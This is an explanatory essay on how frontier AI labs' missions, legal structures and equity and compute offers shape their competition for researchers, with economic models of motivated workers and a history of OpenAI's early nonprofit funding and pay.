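# Mission, profit and the competition for researchers in AI labs

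## AI labs, their legal forms and the market for researchers

Frontier labs are companies that train AI models among the most capable of their time. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021; Google DeepMind; Meta; and xAI, which Elon Musk started in 2023. A lab's mission is the public purpose it states for itself, whether or not it has legal force. OpenAI and Anthropic have a public purpose in their legal documents. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI teams are part of listed corporations that answer to shareholders, and xAI belongs to Musk's rocket company, SpaceX.

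All of these labs recruit from the same small group of researchers, which creates a difficulty for anyone who founds a lab to serve the public. A lab has little influence over how AI develops unless its models are among the best. Building such models takes researchers whom richer companies also want, and those researchers expect shares in a growing company and access to many expensive chips. Investors pay for the chips and want a return. In *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance*, the law professors McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024) saw no easy solution. They wrote that for-profit companies can lure engineers away with higher pay or faster progress, and that a nonprofit that tries to compete will probably have to become more like them.

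### What a mission statement does

OpenAI's mission is to "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" (*Our structure*), where artificial general intelligence (AGI) means roughly AI that can do most human work. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed to sell shares to the public, gives the company's mission as the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit. xAI is now a conventional company, but it once had a similar kind of purpose. It became a benefit corporation in April 2023 with the aim of a "material positive impact on society and the environment", and gave up that status in May 2024, according to the Future of Life Institute, which grades AI labs on safety.

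Statements like these have three functions, one of which is legal. A purpose in a company's certificate of incorporation, its founding document, can bind the directors, and how tightly depends on the type of company and on any promises made to regulators. The rule for OpenAI's directors is unusually strict. On safety and security issues, they may consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. Delaware's attorney general obtained this condition in 2025, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

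A mission is also a signal to people outside the company, including job applicants and regulators. Fore (2026) noted in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average* that OpenAI asks for "mission alignment" alongside technical skill in its job advertisements. McDonnell and Rozenshtein worry that an unusual structure could lull regulators into supervising a lab less than they should. The signal can outlast the legal commitment. The Future of Life Institute found, for example, that xAI kept describing itself in court as a Nevada benefit corporation until May 2025, a year after it had stopped being one.

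Finally, employees use the mission to judge what their managers do, which doesn't require a court. OpenAI's Charter, a statement of principles, promises that the company will stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that comes close to AGI first and will help it instead. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), which criticizes the restructuring, points out that this promise is not in the certificate of incorporation and so does not legally bind the company. Employees can still hold managers to the promise or resign over it.

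### Ordinary corporations, nonprofits and public benefit corporations

A board of directors oversees a corporation and picks its chief executive, who hires and manages the staff. Directors have a legal duty, called a fiduciary duty, and the main legal forms differ in whose interests or what purpose it requires them to serve.

In an ordinary corporation, the directors serve the shareholders. Most large American companies incorporate in Delaware, where the norm favours returns to shareholders when safety and profit conflict. McDonnell and Rozenshtein add that courts defer to managers' business judgement, which gives safety-minded managers considerable discretion. Shareholders can sue directors on the company's behalf in a derivative suit, and Delaware sets no minimum holding for doing so, as the online law textbook Open Casebook notes. Any surplus eventually goes to the shareholders as dividends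 or a higher share price.

A nonprofit has no shareholders. Its directors serve its stated purpose, and it must put any surplus back into that purpose. The state attorney general represents the beneficiaries and can take the directors to court. The Delaware Department of Justice describes OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". Nonprofit boards usually choose their own successors, which protects them from investors but leaves few people able to correct them. A more practical drawback for an AI lab is that a nonprofit cannot sell shares to investors or give them to staff. In 2019, OpenAI responded to this by creating a for-profit subsidiary, which the nonprofit controlled, and capping what investors and employees could earn from it.

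A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company with an added duty. Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires a PBC's directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation. A PBC can distribute its surplus to stockholders, as an ordinary corporation can.

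The balancing duty is weaker than it sounds. Directors owe no duty to the members of the public whom the stated benefit concerns, and those people cannot sue. A decision satisfies the balancing duty if the director is informed and has no conflict of interest, unless it is so bad that no person of sound judgement would approve it. Only stockholders who together own at least 2% of the shares can sue over the balance. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that OpenAI was seeking a $1.25 trillion valuation in December 2026, at which a 2% stake would cost $25 billion. OpenAI's nonprofit foundation and Microsoft each held about a quarter of the company in late 2025, well above this threshold, but hardly any employee could reach it.

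Once a PBC is listed on a stock market, the threshold for suing becomes 2% of its shares or $2 million worth of them, whichever is less, so a small group of investors or employees could sue a company worth a trillion dollars. They would still have to win under the same test, which is lenient toward the defendants.

Reporting requirements are similarly light. At least once every two years, a PBC must give its stockholders a statement on how it has promoted its public benefit. The statement must include the objectives the board has chosen, the standards it has chosen for measuring progress, factual information and an assessment of success. The company need not publish the statement or seek outside certification unless its certificate of incorporation or bylaws require it.

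McDonnell and Rozenshtein concluded in 2024 that PBC status alone would be "a fig leaf" for OpenAI, since a company can cite the public interest while pursuing profit and little in the statute will stop it. OpenAI accepted its special rule on safety decisions a year later, so their judgement now fits the statute alone better than it fits OpenAI. Their larger point still holds that who chooses the directors matters more than the directors' duties, because a board elected by investors has reason to read a vague duty in the investors' favour.

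### How labs pay researchers

Researchers are paid mainly in salary and equity (shares or similar claims on the company's value), and equity is much the larger part at the top labs. Salaries at OpenAI typically start above $200,000, while stock compensation averaged $1.5 million for each of its roughly 4,000 employees in 2025, according to Wall Street Journal figures reported by Fore. Google's average before it went public in 2004 was about a sixth of that, adjusted for inflation. OpenAI's researchers probably receive more than the company's average, which covers all employees. An investor at Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm, told Fortune that research scientists at well-funded start-ups can get stock grants of $2 million to $4 million.

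These grants are expensive even for a fast-growing company. According to an analysis that TechSpot described, OpenAI's stock pay equaled about 46% of its revenue in 2025, compared with an average of 6% for technology companies before they go public.

Employees earn their equity grant over time, through a process called vesting. American start-ups normally spread vesting over four years with a one-year "cliff", so anyone who leaves in the first year gets nothing. A researcher who leaves gives up the unvested part, and a rival that wants to hire them often has to make up the loss. TechSpot reported that OpenAI had a six-month cliff and then abolished it. New recruits now risk less by joining, but they also lose less if they leave soon afterwards. Peter Walker of Carta, which manages share records for start-ups, doubted that most start-ups would follow. In *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting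 Cliff for Employees*, he wrote that pay for AI engineers had risen by over 30% in twelve months, while the typical start-up recruit in 2025 was getting half as much equity as one in 2022.

Shares in a private company are hard to sell, so labs arrange tender offers, in which investors buy shares from employees at a set price. Goldman (2024) reports in *Hundreds of OpenAI’s current and ex-employees* that in December 2024 about 400 current and former OpenAI employees could each sell up to $10 million of shares to the Japanese investor SoftBank, at $210 a share. A later and much larger sale totaled $6.6 billion. More than 600 people took part and about 75 reached the $30 million limit, according to Augment's *OpenAI's $6.6B Tender*, so roughly an eighth of the sellers received about a third of the money. Augment, which has a commercial interest in private share sales, argues that OpenAI designed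 the tender to keep the few people with the largest outside offers. The figures are consistent with that, but they would look much the same if OpenAI had simply let its earliest employees sell their shares.

### Why researchers are scarce

According to *Now More Than Ever, Foundational AI Research and Infrastructure* (2025), the share of new AI PhDs who went into industry rather than academia rose from 41% in 2011 to 71% in 2022, and universities' loss of these researchers could hinder the training of the next generation.

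Universities also have trouble giving people the experience that frontier labs most need, which is training very large models. Industry produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024, and the research group Epoch AI found none that came from academia. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) cites those figures alongside a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs, the chips that train AI models, at a time, and some 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Most people with frontier experience therefore gained it at a frontier lab, and a lab that wants more of them has to hire them from a competitor.

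*Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) finds that the leading firms account for a rising share of AI hires and occupy more central positions in the network of moves between employers. Labs end up "paying repeatedly to recruit or retain the same small circle of people", according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026). Each departure can also interrupt a project and unsettle the colleagues who stay, because long research programmes depend on teams whose members know and trust one another.

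### Computing power as part of the job offer

Researchers need computing power ("compute") to test their ideas, so access to it affects what they can achieve and how fast their reputations grow. TechSpot reported in 2026 that job candidates have begun to ask about compute alongside pay, and labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic ration it internally almost like a budget.

Employers use compute to keep researchers. When Anna Goldie was leaving Google to start a company, Google offered her compute to stay. Goldie said in The Star's *Google’s own AI researchers jockey for access to its computing* (2026) that the new company raised $335 million and obtained about as much compute, without her having to ask "10 layers above me" for permission. Employers can also steer research through how they allocate compute, without giving direct orders. Tom McGrath, who left Google in 2023, described a "carrot of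 compute" and promotion that draws researchers at the top labs into work on language models even when their real interests are elsewhere.

It is hard to say how much compute matters to researchers compared with money. When several people left Thinking Machines, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, Fortune (2026) suggested that its lack of large computing clusters might be one reason. One anonymous former OpenAI researcher, who was in touch with the start-up's employees, thought the departures had more to do with money. The two explanations overlap, since a lab with enough capital can offer both compute and money. McDonnell and Rozenshtein expect cutting-edge work to attract even engineers who care little about money and worry about AI's risks. If they are right, a mission-driven lab cannot rely on conviction alone to attract staff, and has to raise enough capital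 to stay near the frontier.

### The main labs in December 2026

AI labs are now turning to the stock market for capital. Anthropic applied in October 2026 to list on Nasdaq, and the following month The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) looked ahead to its first years as a publicly traded company. OpenAI has waited, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, cited safety and alignment work in calling 2026 an "ill-advised moment" to list, according to Stan's *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026* (2026). Weak demand may also have contributed, since EconoTimes reports that OpenAI has since cut its private fundraising target after investors showed less interest than it expected. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reported that SpaceX, which owns xAI, was heading for a listing ahead of both companies.

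A company can go public without giving outside investors control. Google's founders keep voting control with a smaller financial stake through dual-class shares, which carry unequal votes, as Straight Arrow News' *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* explains. Anthropic has gone further by having a trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, elect most of its directors. However, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust.

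| Lab | Legal form | Who elects the board | Shares listed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Delaware PBC under a nonprofit foundation | The foundation appoints every director; a two-thirds shareholder vote can remove some | No; offering expected in the first half of 2027 |
| Anthropic | Delaware PBC | The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority; stockholders elect the rest, with 50.1% of votes going to the founders' company at the public offering | Applied in October 2026 to list on Nasdaq |
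| Google DeepMind | Part of Google, whose parent Alphabet is an ordinary corporation | Alphabet's stockholders, with voting control in the founders' hands | Yes, through Alphabet |
| Meta | Ordinary corporation | Stockholders, with a majority of votes in Mark Zuckerberg's hands | Yes |
| xAI | Ordinary for-profit company since May 2024 | Its parent, SpaceX, which Elon Musk controls | Not separately; SpaceX was preparing to list in mid-2026 |

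## How a mission can lower what a lab must pay

Some people will take less money to do work they believe in. Economists call the pay they give up a compensating differential, a term that also covers the extra pay for night shifts or dangerous work. A researcher with two offers will choose the mission-driven lab unless the rival's offer is higher by more than the mission is worth to them.

Suppose the mission-driven lab offers $1.0 million a year, the rival offers $1.5 million, and the researcher would give up as much as $0.6 million a year for the mission. The mission-driven lab's job is worth $1.6 million to them, so they take it. The lab could have hired them for as little as $0.9 million. Now the rival raises its offer to $10 million. If the researcher still values the mission at $0.6 million, the lab must pay at least $9.4 million to keep them. The lab's largest possible saving falls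 from 40% of the rival's offer to 6%.

Researchers differ in how much they value the mission, and a lab cannot observe this directly, though it can try to find out in interviews. If the lab offers $1.0 million and a rival offers $1.5 million, the lab attracts everyone who values its mission at $0.5 million or more. Once it has hired all of them, it can grow only by narrowing the pay gap or by persuading more people to value the mission. If it raises pay for everyone, its most committed staff get more than it needed to offer them. A lab of fifty committed researchers can therefore pay less per person than a lab of several thousand with the same mission.

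### Motivation, bonuses and effort

*Competition and incentives with motivated agents* (Besley and Ghatak, 2005) models how the mission affects how hard people work as well as where they work. In a simple form of the model, a worker's effort e is the probability that a project succeeds. Effort costs the worker e²/2, so each extra bit is harder than the last. Success is worth π to the employer and gives the worker a bonus b plus satisfaction θ, the value they put on advancing the mission. The employer cannot fine the worker for failure, and a fixed salary would produce no extra effort, so the employer pays only the bonus unless competition forces it to pay more.

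The worker chooses the effort that maximizes e(b + θ) − e²/2, which is e = b + θ. A unit of motivation adds as much effort as a unit of bonus. The employer keeps π − b if the project succeeds, so it expects to earn (b + θ)(π − b). If the worker has no better job to go to and θ is at most π, the employer expects to earn the most by setting b = (π − θ)/2, and the worker's effort is then (π + θ)/2.

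A more motivated worker therefore gets a smaller bonus and works harder. The bonus is smaller because the employer has to pay it on every success, including those the worker would have achieved out of conviction. The more effort the worker gives freely, the more it costs the employer to get a little extra.

If π = 1, an unmotivated worker (θ = 0) gets a bonus of 0.5 and makes an effort of 0.5, and the employer expects to earn 0.25. With a motivated worker (θ = 0.4), the bonus falls to 0.3, effort rises to 0.7 and the employer expects to earn 0.49. The motivated worker earns the smaller bonus more often, so their expected pay falls only from 0.25 to 0.21. Of the employer's gain of 0.24, 0.20 comes from extra output and 0.04 from lower pay.

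Under the bonuses above, the job is worth e²/2 to the worker after subtracting the cost of effort, which is 0.125 for the unmotivated worker and 0.245 for the motivated one. If another employer offers the worker a job with a higher value, u, the first employer has to raise the bonus until b + θ equals √(2u).

| Value of the worker's alternative (u) | Motivation (θ) | Bonus | Effort | Employer's expected earnings |
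|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too low to matter | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Too low to matter | 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| 0.32 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| 0.32 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.50 | 0.4 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

When outside offers are good enough to matter for both workers, they make the same effort, but the motivated worker's bonus is lower by exactly θ, the compensating differential from the first example. An employer without a mission earns nothing once the outside offer is worth 0.50, while one with a mission still earns 0.40. Beyond that point success is certain and higher pay brings no more effort, so each further improvement in the outside offer reduces the employer's earnings by the same amount. Those earnings reach zero when the outside offer is worth 0.90, so the mission lets the employer withstand an outside offer that is better by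 0.40, the value of θ.

In this model, a worker's motivation depends on the match with the employer. The same researcher might have a θ of 0.4 at one lab and zero at another. Besley and Ghatak argue that matching people with organizations whose missions they share reduces the need for strong financial incentives. By the same reasoning, mission drift can raise what a lab must pay. If its staff stop believing in the lab and θ falls from 0.4 to zero while the alternative is worth 0.32, the bonus it has to pay doubles from 0.4 to 0.8.

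### Why a limit on profit can make a promise believable

A mission lowers pay only if recruits believe it, and much of what an AI lab promises concerns future decisions that no employment contract can specify. The legal scholar Henry Hansmann argued in 1980 that customers similarly struggle to judge some services, such as hospitals and nurseries, and may trust a nonprofit more because it cannot pay its profits to owners. *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise* (Hwang and Lund, 2025) extends the argument to staff, saying that nonprofit status assures them their work will advance the organization's purpose and not become shareholders' profit.

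In *Not-for-profit entrepreneurs*, Glaeser and Shleifer (2001) turned Hansmann's idea into a model in which even a selfish founder might choose to run a nonprofit. The customer pays before the founder chooses the product's quality, which no court can verify. Cutting quality saves money but damages the founder's reputation or troubles their conscience. A nonprofit's founder can take the savings only as perks, such as a better office or shorter hours, which they value less than cash.

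For example, suppose a shortcut saves $100 and does $60 worth of damage to the founder's reputation. A founder who can keep the $100 takes the shortcut and comes out $40 ahead. A nonprofit's founder, who has to spend the $100 on perks they value at $50, would end up $10 worse off and refuses it. The two founders may be equally honest, but customers can foresee the difference and will pay the nonprofit more from the start.

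Glaeser and Shleifer apply the same reasoning to employees. People may invest more in skills that are useful only at their current workplace if the owner has less to gain from cutting their pay later. Actors in a repertory theatre spend years with one company and worry that it will underpay or fire them. Hospital doctors may worry that owners will take the profits. Nonprofit status can commit the hospital to spending that money on doctors' wages and perks, including research. A researcher who turns down other offers to spend three years on a safety project at one lab takes a similar risk.

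A limit on profit can also affect how much effort employees donate. Hwang and Lund cite work by Patrick Francois (2003), who argued that nonprofits are better than for-profit firms at getting effort from workers who care about the service itself. Suppose a researcher gives up weekends to test a model for dangerous behaviour. The owner of a for-profit lab could then hire one fewer tester and keep the salary. The model would be no safer and the owner would be richer, so a researcher who foresees this has little reason to give up the weekends. A nonprofit's managers cannot keep the salary, so the extra work is more likely to make the model safer.

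This protection is only as strong as the limit on profit. Glaeser and Shleifer point out that it fails if the founder can collect the revenue, convert the organization to for-profit status and keep the gains. American hospitals sometimes convert, but under restrictions on what happens to the profits, and Glaeser and Shleifer still regarded nonprofit status as a fairly credible commitment. Employees who have accepted low pay for years face the same risk as customers who have paid in advance, because a conversion could give investors part of the pay those employees gave up. The temptation to convert also grows as the organization succeeds. In the model, a very profitable firm is unlikely to be a nonprofit, since its founder would have to give up a large amount of cash for perks of little extra value.

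A cap on profit, such as OpenAI's from 2019, is a weaker commitment than a ban. Until investors reach the cap, they still receive each additional dollar, so they have much the same reasons to cut corners as they would without it. A public benefit corporation such as Anthropic has no limit on profit. Hwang and Lund still open with Anthropic as a modern example of nonprofit enterprise, because they include businesses that a charitable trust controls. But Anthropic's employees lack the assurance that Hansmann's theory depends on, so they have to trust the people who control the company.

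Even a complete ban on paying out profits may be a weaker safeguard than it seems. *Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026) argues that nonprofits are not generally more trustworthy than for-profits, and that it is a mistake to compare what their managers would personally gain by cheating. Glaeser and Shleifer's result rests on such a comparison. Their two founders face the same damage to reputation or conscience and differ only in how much they can enjoy the savings. If a nonprofit's managers also suffered less when quality fell, for example because no shareholders were watching, they could be just as likely to let it fall.

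A ban on profits also leaves open who will benefit from the money a lab keeps. In *The Governance of Not-For-Profit Firms*, Glaeser (2002) modeled nonprofits and reviewed hospitals, museums, universities and the church, finding signs that elite workers had captured all four. Glaeser argued that nonprofits often come to resemble workers' cooperatives, although these four still performed their basic missions reasonably well, probably because they had to compete. Because AI researchers are scarce, they would be well placed to do what senior doctors and professors have done. A lab that limits profit might then spend the surplus it keeps from investors on salaries and on computing power for projects its researchers like.

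### What scientists and freelancers gave up

It is hard to measure how much pay people give up for a job they value, because able people tend to get jobs that are better in every respect. A strong scientist may have both a high salary and the freedom to publish, while a weaker one has neither. Comparing the two would make it look as if employers paid scientists extra to accept that freedom.

Many postdoctoral biologists receive several job offers before they accept one. In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, Stern (2004) compared the offers each person had received and found that jobs allowing more science, roughly the freedom to do and publish research, tended to pay less. This held for jobs outside universities alone, but it depended on comparing offers to the same person. Stern concluded that scientists accept lower pay in order to do science, after allowing for how able employers think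 they are.

Of the studies discussed here, Stern's has the subjects most like AI researchers, since they were highly trained and had real alternatives. However, they gave up money to do science, and the wish to publish can be selfish. Publications build a reputation that helps a scientist get the next job, so part of the lower pay may have been an investment in later earnings. A company can also let its scientists publish without having any public mission.

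Burbano (2016), in *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements*, tested something closer to a mission, using real jobs on two online marketplaces. Burbano randomly varied whether workers received information about the employer's social responsibility, then observed what pay they would accept. The workers did not know they were in an experiment. Random assignment deals with the problem Stern faced, because workers who got the message should on average have been as able as those who did not.

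In one experiment, a real start-up was hiring freelancers on Elance, where they bid for jobs typically worth hundreds of dollars. Those who had learned about the employer's social responsibility bid 44% less for the same job. In the other, a fictitious company was hiring on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where tasks usually take a few minutes and rarely pay more than a dollar. The message about social responsibility had only a weak effect on the average worker there, but a clearer one on the best performers, who gave up the extra pay they would otherwise have demanded.

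Burbano also asked workers in the Mechanical Turk experiment how they had understood the message. Their answers suggested that they took it as a sign that the employer was trustworthy and would treat them fairly. The answers gave less support to the idea that working for a good cause made them feel better about themselves. If the first explanation is right, even an entirely selfish worker would accept less pay from a responsible employer. The discount would then measure how much pay people give up for fair treatment when they know little about an employer, rather than how much they would give up for its cause.

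Both employers in Burbano's study were for-profit companies. Frank and Smith (2014), whose experiment Burbano describes, compared two charitable organizations on Mechanical Turk and found that people would work for less at the more socially useful one. This suggests that workers place some value on the purpose itself, at least when the sums are tiny.

Researchers have also studied what happens after people take the job. Hwang and Lund cite a study by Gartenberg, Prat and Serafeim (2019) of nearly 500,000 people at 429 firms. Firms whose employees reported both a strong purpose and clarity about it had better accounting results and stock returns. This is a correlation, and success may make it easier for managers to be clear about purpose and for staff to believe in their work.

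Experiments avoid that problem, but their results conflict. In a field experiment on recruitment by Hedblom, Hickman and List (2019), presenting the employer as socially responsible attracted more productive workers, who put in more effort for no extra pay. But List and Momeni (2017), in *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, employed more than 3,000 people and found that introducing social responsibility into the job led 20% more employees to shirk their main duty. This may be due to moral licensing, where people who feel they have already done some good allow themselves to behave a little worse elsewhere.

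The two findings, both from studies John List worked on, can both be true. A message about social responsibility can attract better applicants and still give employees an excuse to shirk. The employer's overall gain depends on which effect is larger, and that probably varies with the job. The shirking result may apply less to a researcher whose daily work is the mission than to someone doing a routine task for a company that also gives to charity.

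### From small jobs to offers of millions

A freelancer who bids 44% less for a $300 job gives up $132. The same percentage of a $10 million offer would be $4.4 million. The freelancer's bid doesn't show that a researcher would give up that much, because the value people place on a mission may change with the money at stake.

The researcher in the first example would have accepted $0.9 million instead of $1.5 million. If the mission is worth a fixed $0.6 million to them, the lab must pay $9.4 million to match a $10 million offer. If they would always accept 40% less, it must pay only $6 million. The second assumption is somewhat plausible, because an extra million dollars makes less difference to someone who already has several million, so they can more easily give it up for a mission.

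Altruism can also be a reason to accept a rival's higher offer. A researcher who wants to reduce the risks of AI could take the $10 million, live on one million and give the rest to other people who work on safety. The more the rival offers, the more good the donations could do, so a researcher who stays for altruistic reasons has to believe that their own work at the mission-driven lab does more good than the donations would. People who care about belonging to the right organization would not see donating as a substitute for working there, but those who care only about results might leave for a large enough offer.

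Burbano's explanation based on trust applies less well to AI researchers. A freelancer who has never met an employer may take a few lines about its good deeds as useful evidence of how it will treat them. AI researchers work in a small field and can ask former colleagues what a lab is like, so they would rely less on a statement about the mission and more on the lab's record of keeping promises. They also have more reason to check, because they are committing years of their careers.

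Matching a rival's offer might weaken the motivation a lab was relying on. Hwang and Lund cite research suggesting that paying for performance can "crowd out" the wish to do a job for its own sake, especially when outsiders set the targets. They see this as an advantage of nonprofits, which cannot pay their managers in shares. It is unclear how far this applies to AI labs, because most of their equity vests only if researchers stay long enough, and a researcher may not experience that as a reward for any particular piece of work.

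Hwang and Lund write that OpenAI's mission allowed it to hire top staff away from Google and Facebook, which paid more. Their evidence is a magazine article about OpenAI, and they single out one former Google employee in it who joined partly because of the mission. That person's choice fits the theory, but it doesn't show how much less the mission let OpenAI pay on average, or how many people turned it down over pay.

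### Better researchers or only cheaper ones

A lab that pays less because of its mission can end up with less capable researchers. Suppose two researchers both value the lab's mission at $0.6 million, and a rival offers the first $1.5 million and the second, who is more capable, $3 million. If the lab pays everyone $1.0 million, it gets the first but loses the second, whom it would have to pay at least $2.4 million. Economists have long worried about this problem in nonprofits. According to Burbano, comparisons of nonprofit and for-profit wages have given mixed results, probably in part because less productive workers may choose to work for nonprofits. Low nonprofit pay would then reflect only the staff's worse alternatives.

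The lab can avoid the problem by paying each recruit a fixed dollar amount below their best outside offer. Here it could pay $1.0 million and $2.5 million and get both. But then its pay for the best researchers has to rise with the market, however devoted they are, and there are large pay gaps between colleagues. A lab that preferred a narrow pay scale, perhaps because equality seemed to suit its mission, would tend to lose its best researchers first.

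The lab could keep the narrow pay scale if more able people also valued the mission more. Burbano's results give some support for this, because the best performers on Mechanical Turk were willing to give up the premium they otherwise asked for. Burbano also cites Sauermann and Roach (2014), who found that better-qualified scientists would give up more pay for the right to publish. But publishing helps good scientists' careers most, so this is only weak evidence that they would also value a mission more. In this example, a flat $1.0 million would be enough only if the more able researcher valued the mission at $2 million or more, over three times as much as the other does.

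In Besley and Ghatak's model, a lab can earn as much from less able staff if they are motivated enough. Within the range shown in the table, the employer's earnings depend on the sum of π (what a success is worth to the employer) and θ (what it is worth to the worker, apart from pay), not on how that sum is divided. A motivated worker with θ = 0.4 whose successes are worth 1 to the employer is therefore as profitable as an unmotivated worker whose successes are worth 1.4, provided both have the same alternatives. This result could be a poor guide to frontier research, where one person's idea may matter more than many colleagues' long hours, and effort cannot replace it.

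The model also assumes that the worker and the employer want the same project to succeed. A researcher who joined to work on safety might work hardest on tests that delay a profitable product, and managers might see that as a problem. The lab would be paying less for someone who was harder to direct and who might leave if it dropped the safety work.

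## OpenAI's nonprofit and its limit on investor profits, 2015 to 2023

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit. It had no shares to give its staff, and its founders hoped its mission would make up for lower pay. Readers can check how far it did because American nonprofits have to report what they pay their best-paid people, and because many of the founders' emails became public in 2024 through a lawsuit by Elon Musk. Musk co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018. Each side released emails that helped its own case, so the selection is probably skewed, but several give exact figures for pay.

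### Recruiting without shares

In May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Musk that if humanity was going to develop AI anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". Altman suggested that a nonprofit could hold the technology for the world while the people working on it got "startup-like compensation if it works". A month later, he proposed giving researchers a competitive salary and equity in Y Combinator, the start-up investor he then ran. They could still become rich, but their gains would be "uncorrelated to what they build", which would reduce the conflict between their own interests and the lab's purpose. Musk agreed at first, but in a November email that OpenAI (2024) later published, he objected that the Y Combinator stock muddied people's incentives and proposed an ordinary corporation with a nonprofit alongside it.

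The founders went ahead with the nonprofit and promised recruits open research for everyone's benefit. OpenAI's 2016 tax return gave its goal as advancing AI to benefit humanity as a whole, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", and said it wanted to share its plans and capabilities openly. Its leaders expected the openness to be temporary. In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, the research director, wrote to the other founders that it would make sense to be less open as they got closer to building AI, but that until then sharing everything was the right strategy "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied, "Yup." OpenAI dropped the sentence about sharing from its tax return in 2018 (Willison, 2026, *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*). The scientists in Stern's study accepted lower pay for the freedom to do and publish research, so some of OpenAI's early recruits may have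 accepted less money for a benefit that its leaders already planned to reduce.

The pitch worked well at first. Greg Brockman, another founder, offered ten leading researchers a fraction of what Google or Microsoft would have paid, and nine accepted, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025). But Brockman chose whom to ask, and probably started with people who already liked the idea.

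The founders used pay as well as the mission to compete for researchers. On the day of the launch, Altman heard that Google's DeepMind was about to make everyone "massive counteroffers". The next day OpenAI raised the founding team's salaries from $175,000 to $275,000 and asked each person to promise to ignore rival offers. When Brockman asked two months later whether to stick to a flat pay scale, Musk said to go higher, because without the best people OpenAI would "get whipped by Deepmind".

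### What the researchers gave up

By February 2016, Brockman was offering new recruits $175,000 a year and a bonus of about $125,000, which they could take as stock in Y Combinator or SpaceX. In an email to Musk, Brockman also listed what competitors were paying or offering some of the people OpenAI wanted. ProPublica's *Openai Inc*, a collection of the nonprofit's tax returns, shows what three of them were later paid.

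| Researcher | Pay or offer elsewhere, according to Brockman | Pay at OpenAI, from its tax returns |
|---|---|---|
| Ian Goodfellow | $765,000 a year at Google, of which $600,000 was stock | $808,243 in 2016, after joining in March |
| Wojciech Zaremba | About $1.25 million a year, a verbal offer from Facebook | $508,584 in 2017 |
| John Schulman | $250,000 a year, an offer from DeepMind | $275,000 in 2016; $718,728 in 2017 |

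Only Zaremba clearly took a large pay cut, accepting about 40% of what Facebook had offered. OpenAI paid Goodfellow more in ten months than Google had been paying him in a year, but his OpenAI pay included a signing bonus, and Google may have offered him more to stay. Schulman's pay was slightly higher at OpenAI than at DeepMind from the start.

OpenAI's best-paid researcher, Sutskever, received $1.9 million in 2016. He said that other employers had offered him several times as much (Metz 2018, *AI researchers earning over $1m at non-profit organisations*). Even if they had, OpenAI's mission did not allow it to employ him cheaply. Sutskever and Goodfellow together cost OpenAI about a fifth of the donations it received that year.

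Some of the star researchers soon left. Goodfellow returned to Google after 11 months, the roboticist Pieter Abbeel founded a start-up with two colleagues, and Andrej Karpathy went to run AI at Tesla, Musk's car company. "We lose people on comp currently, but pretty much only on comp," Brockman told Musk in January 2018. The theory of compensating differentials predicts such departures. But Brockman was writing to a major donor, so he had a reason to present them as a problem that money could solve. Abbeel and Karpathy also left for jobs with more authority, so pay may not have been their main motive.

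### Why donations ran short

The Chronicle of Philanthropy counted about $137 million in donations to OpenAI in its first four years, around a third of it from Musk. OpenAI's tax returns show $130.5 million for 2016 to 2019. Before the launch, Musk had urged the founders to announce a commitment of $1 billion and promised to cover whatever other donors did not. He eventually gave less than $45 million, according to OpenAI figures reported by Fortune (2024).

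OpenAI's spending rose from $11 million in 2016 to $52 million in 2018, slightly more than it took in that year. Salaries fell as a share of spending, from about 60% to about a quarter, because other costs, including computing, grew much faster. At the end of 2018 the nonprofit had net assets of $2.2 million, enough for about two weeks at that year's rate of spending. Altman told Musk in December 2018 that OpenAI had money for roughly two years. He may have been counting funds it had not yet received.

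In June 2017, Sutskever had explained the growing need for computing power. Researchers had learned to link hundreds of chips to work on a single experiment, so they could run one 100 times larger in about the same time. A lab now needed a cluster 10 to 100 times bigger than before to be competitive. In July, he proposed going from 600 GPUs to 5,000, which would cost $12 million to buy and another $5 million to $6 million to run for a year. This was more than all the donations of 2016, and he expected hardware spending to grow exponentially after that, although AGI might take less than $10 billion of hardware in total.

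Rivals already had far more money than OpenAI. Karpathy estimated in early 2018 that DeepMind's 2016 operating expenses, excluding computing, were about $250 million, 22 times OpenAI's entire spending that year. Musk wrote in December 2018 that several hundred million dollars would not be enough and that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". OpenAI had been raising an average of $34 million a year.

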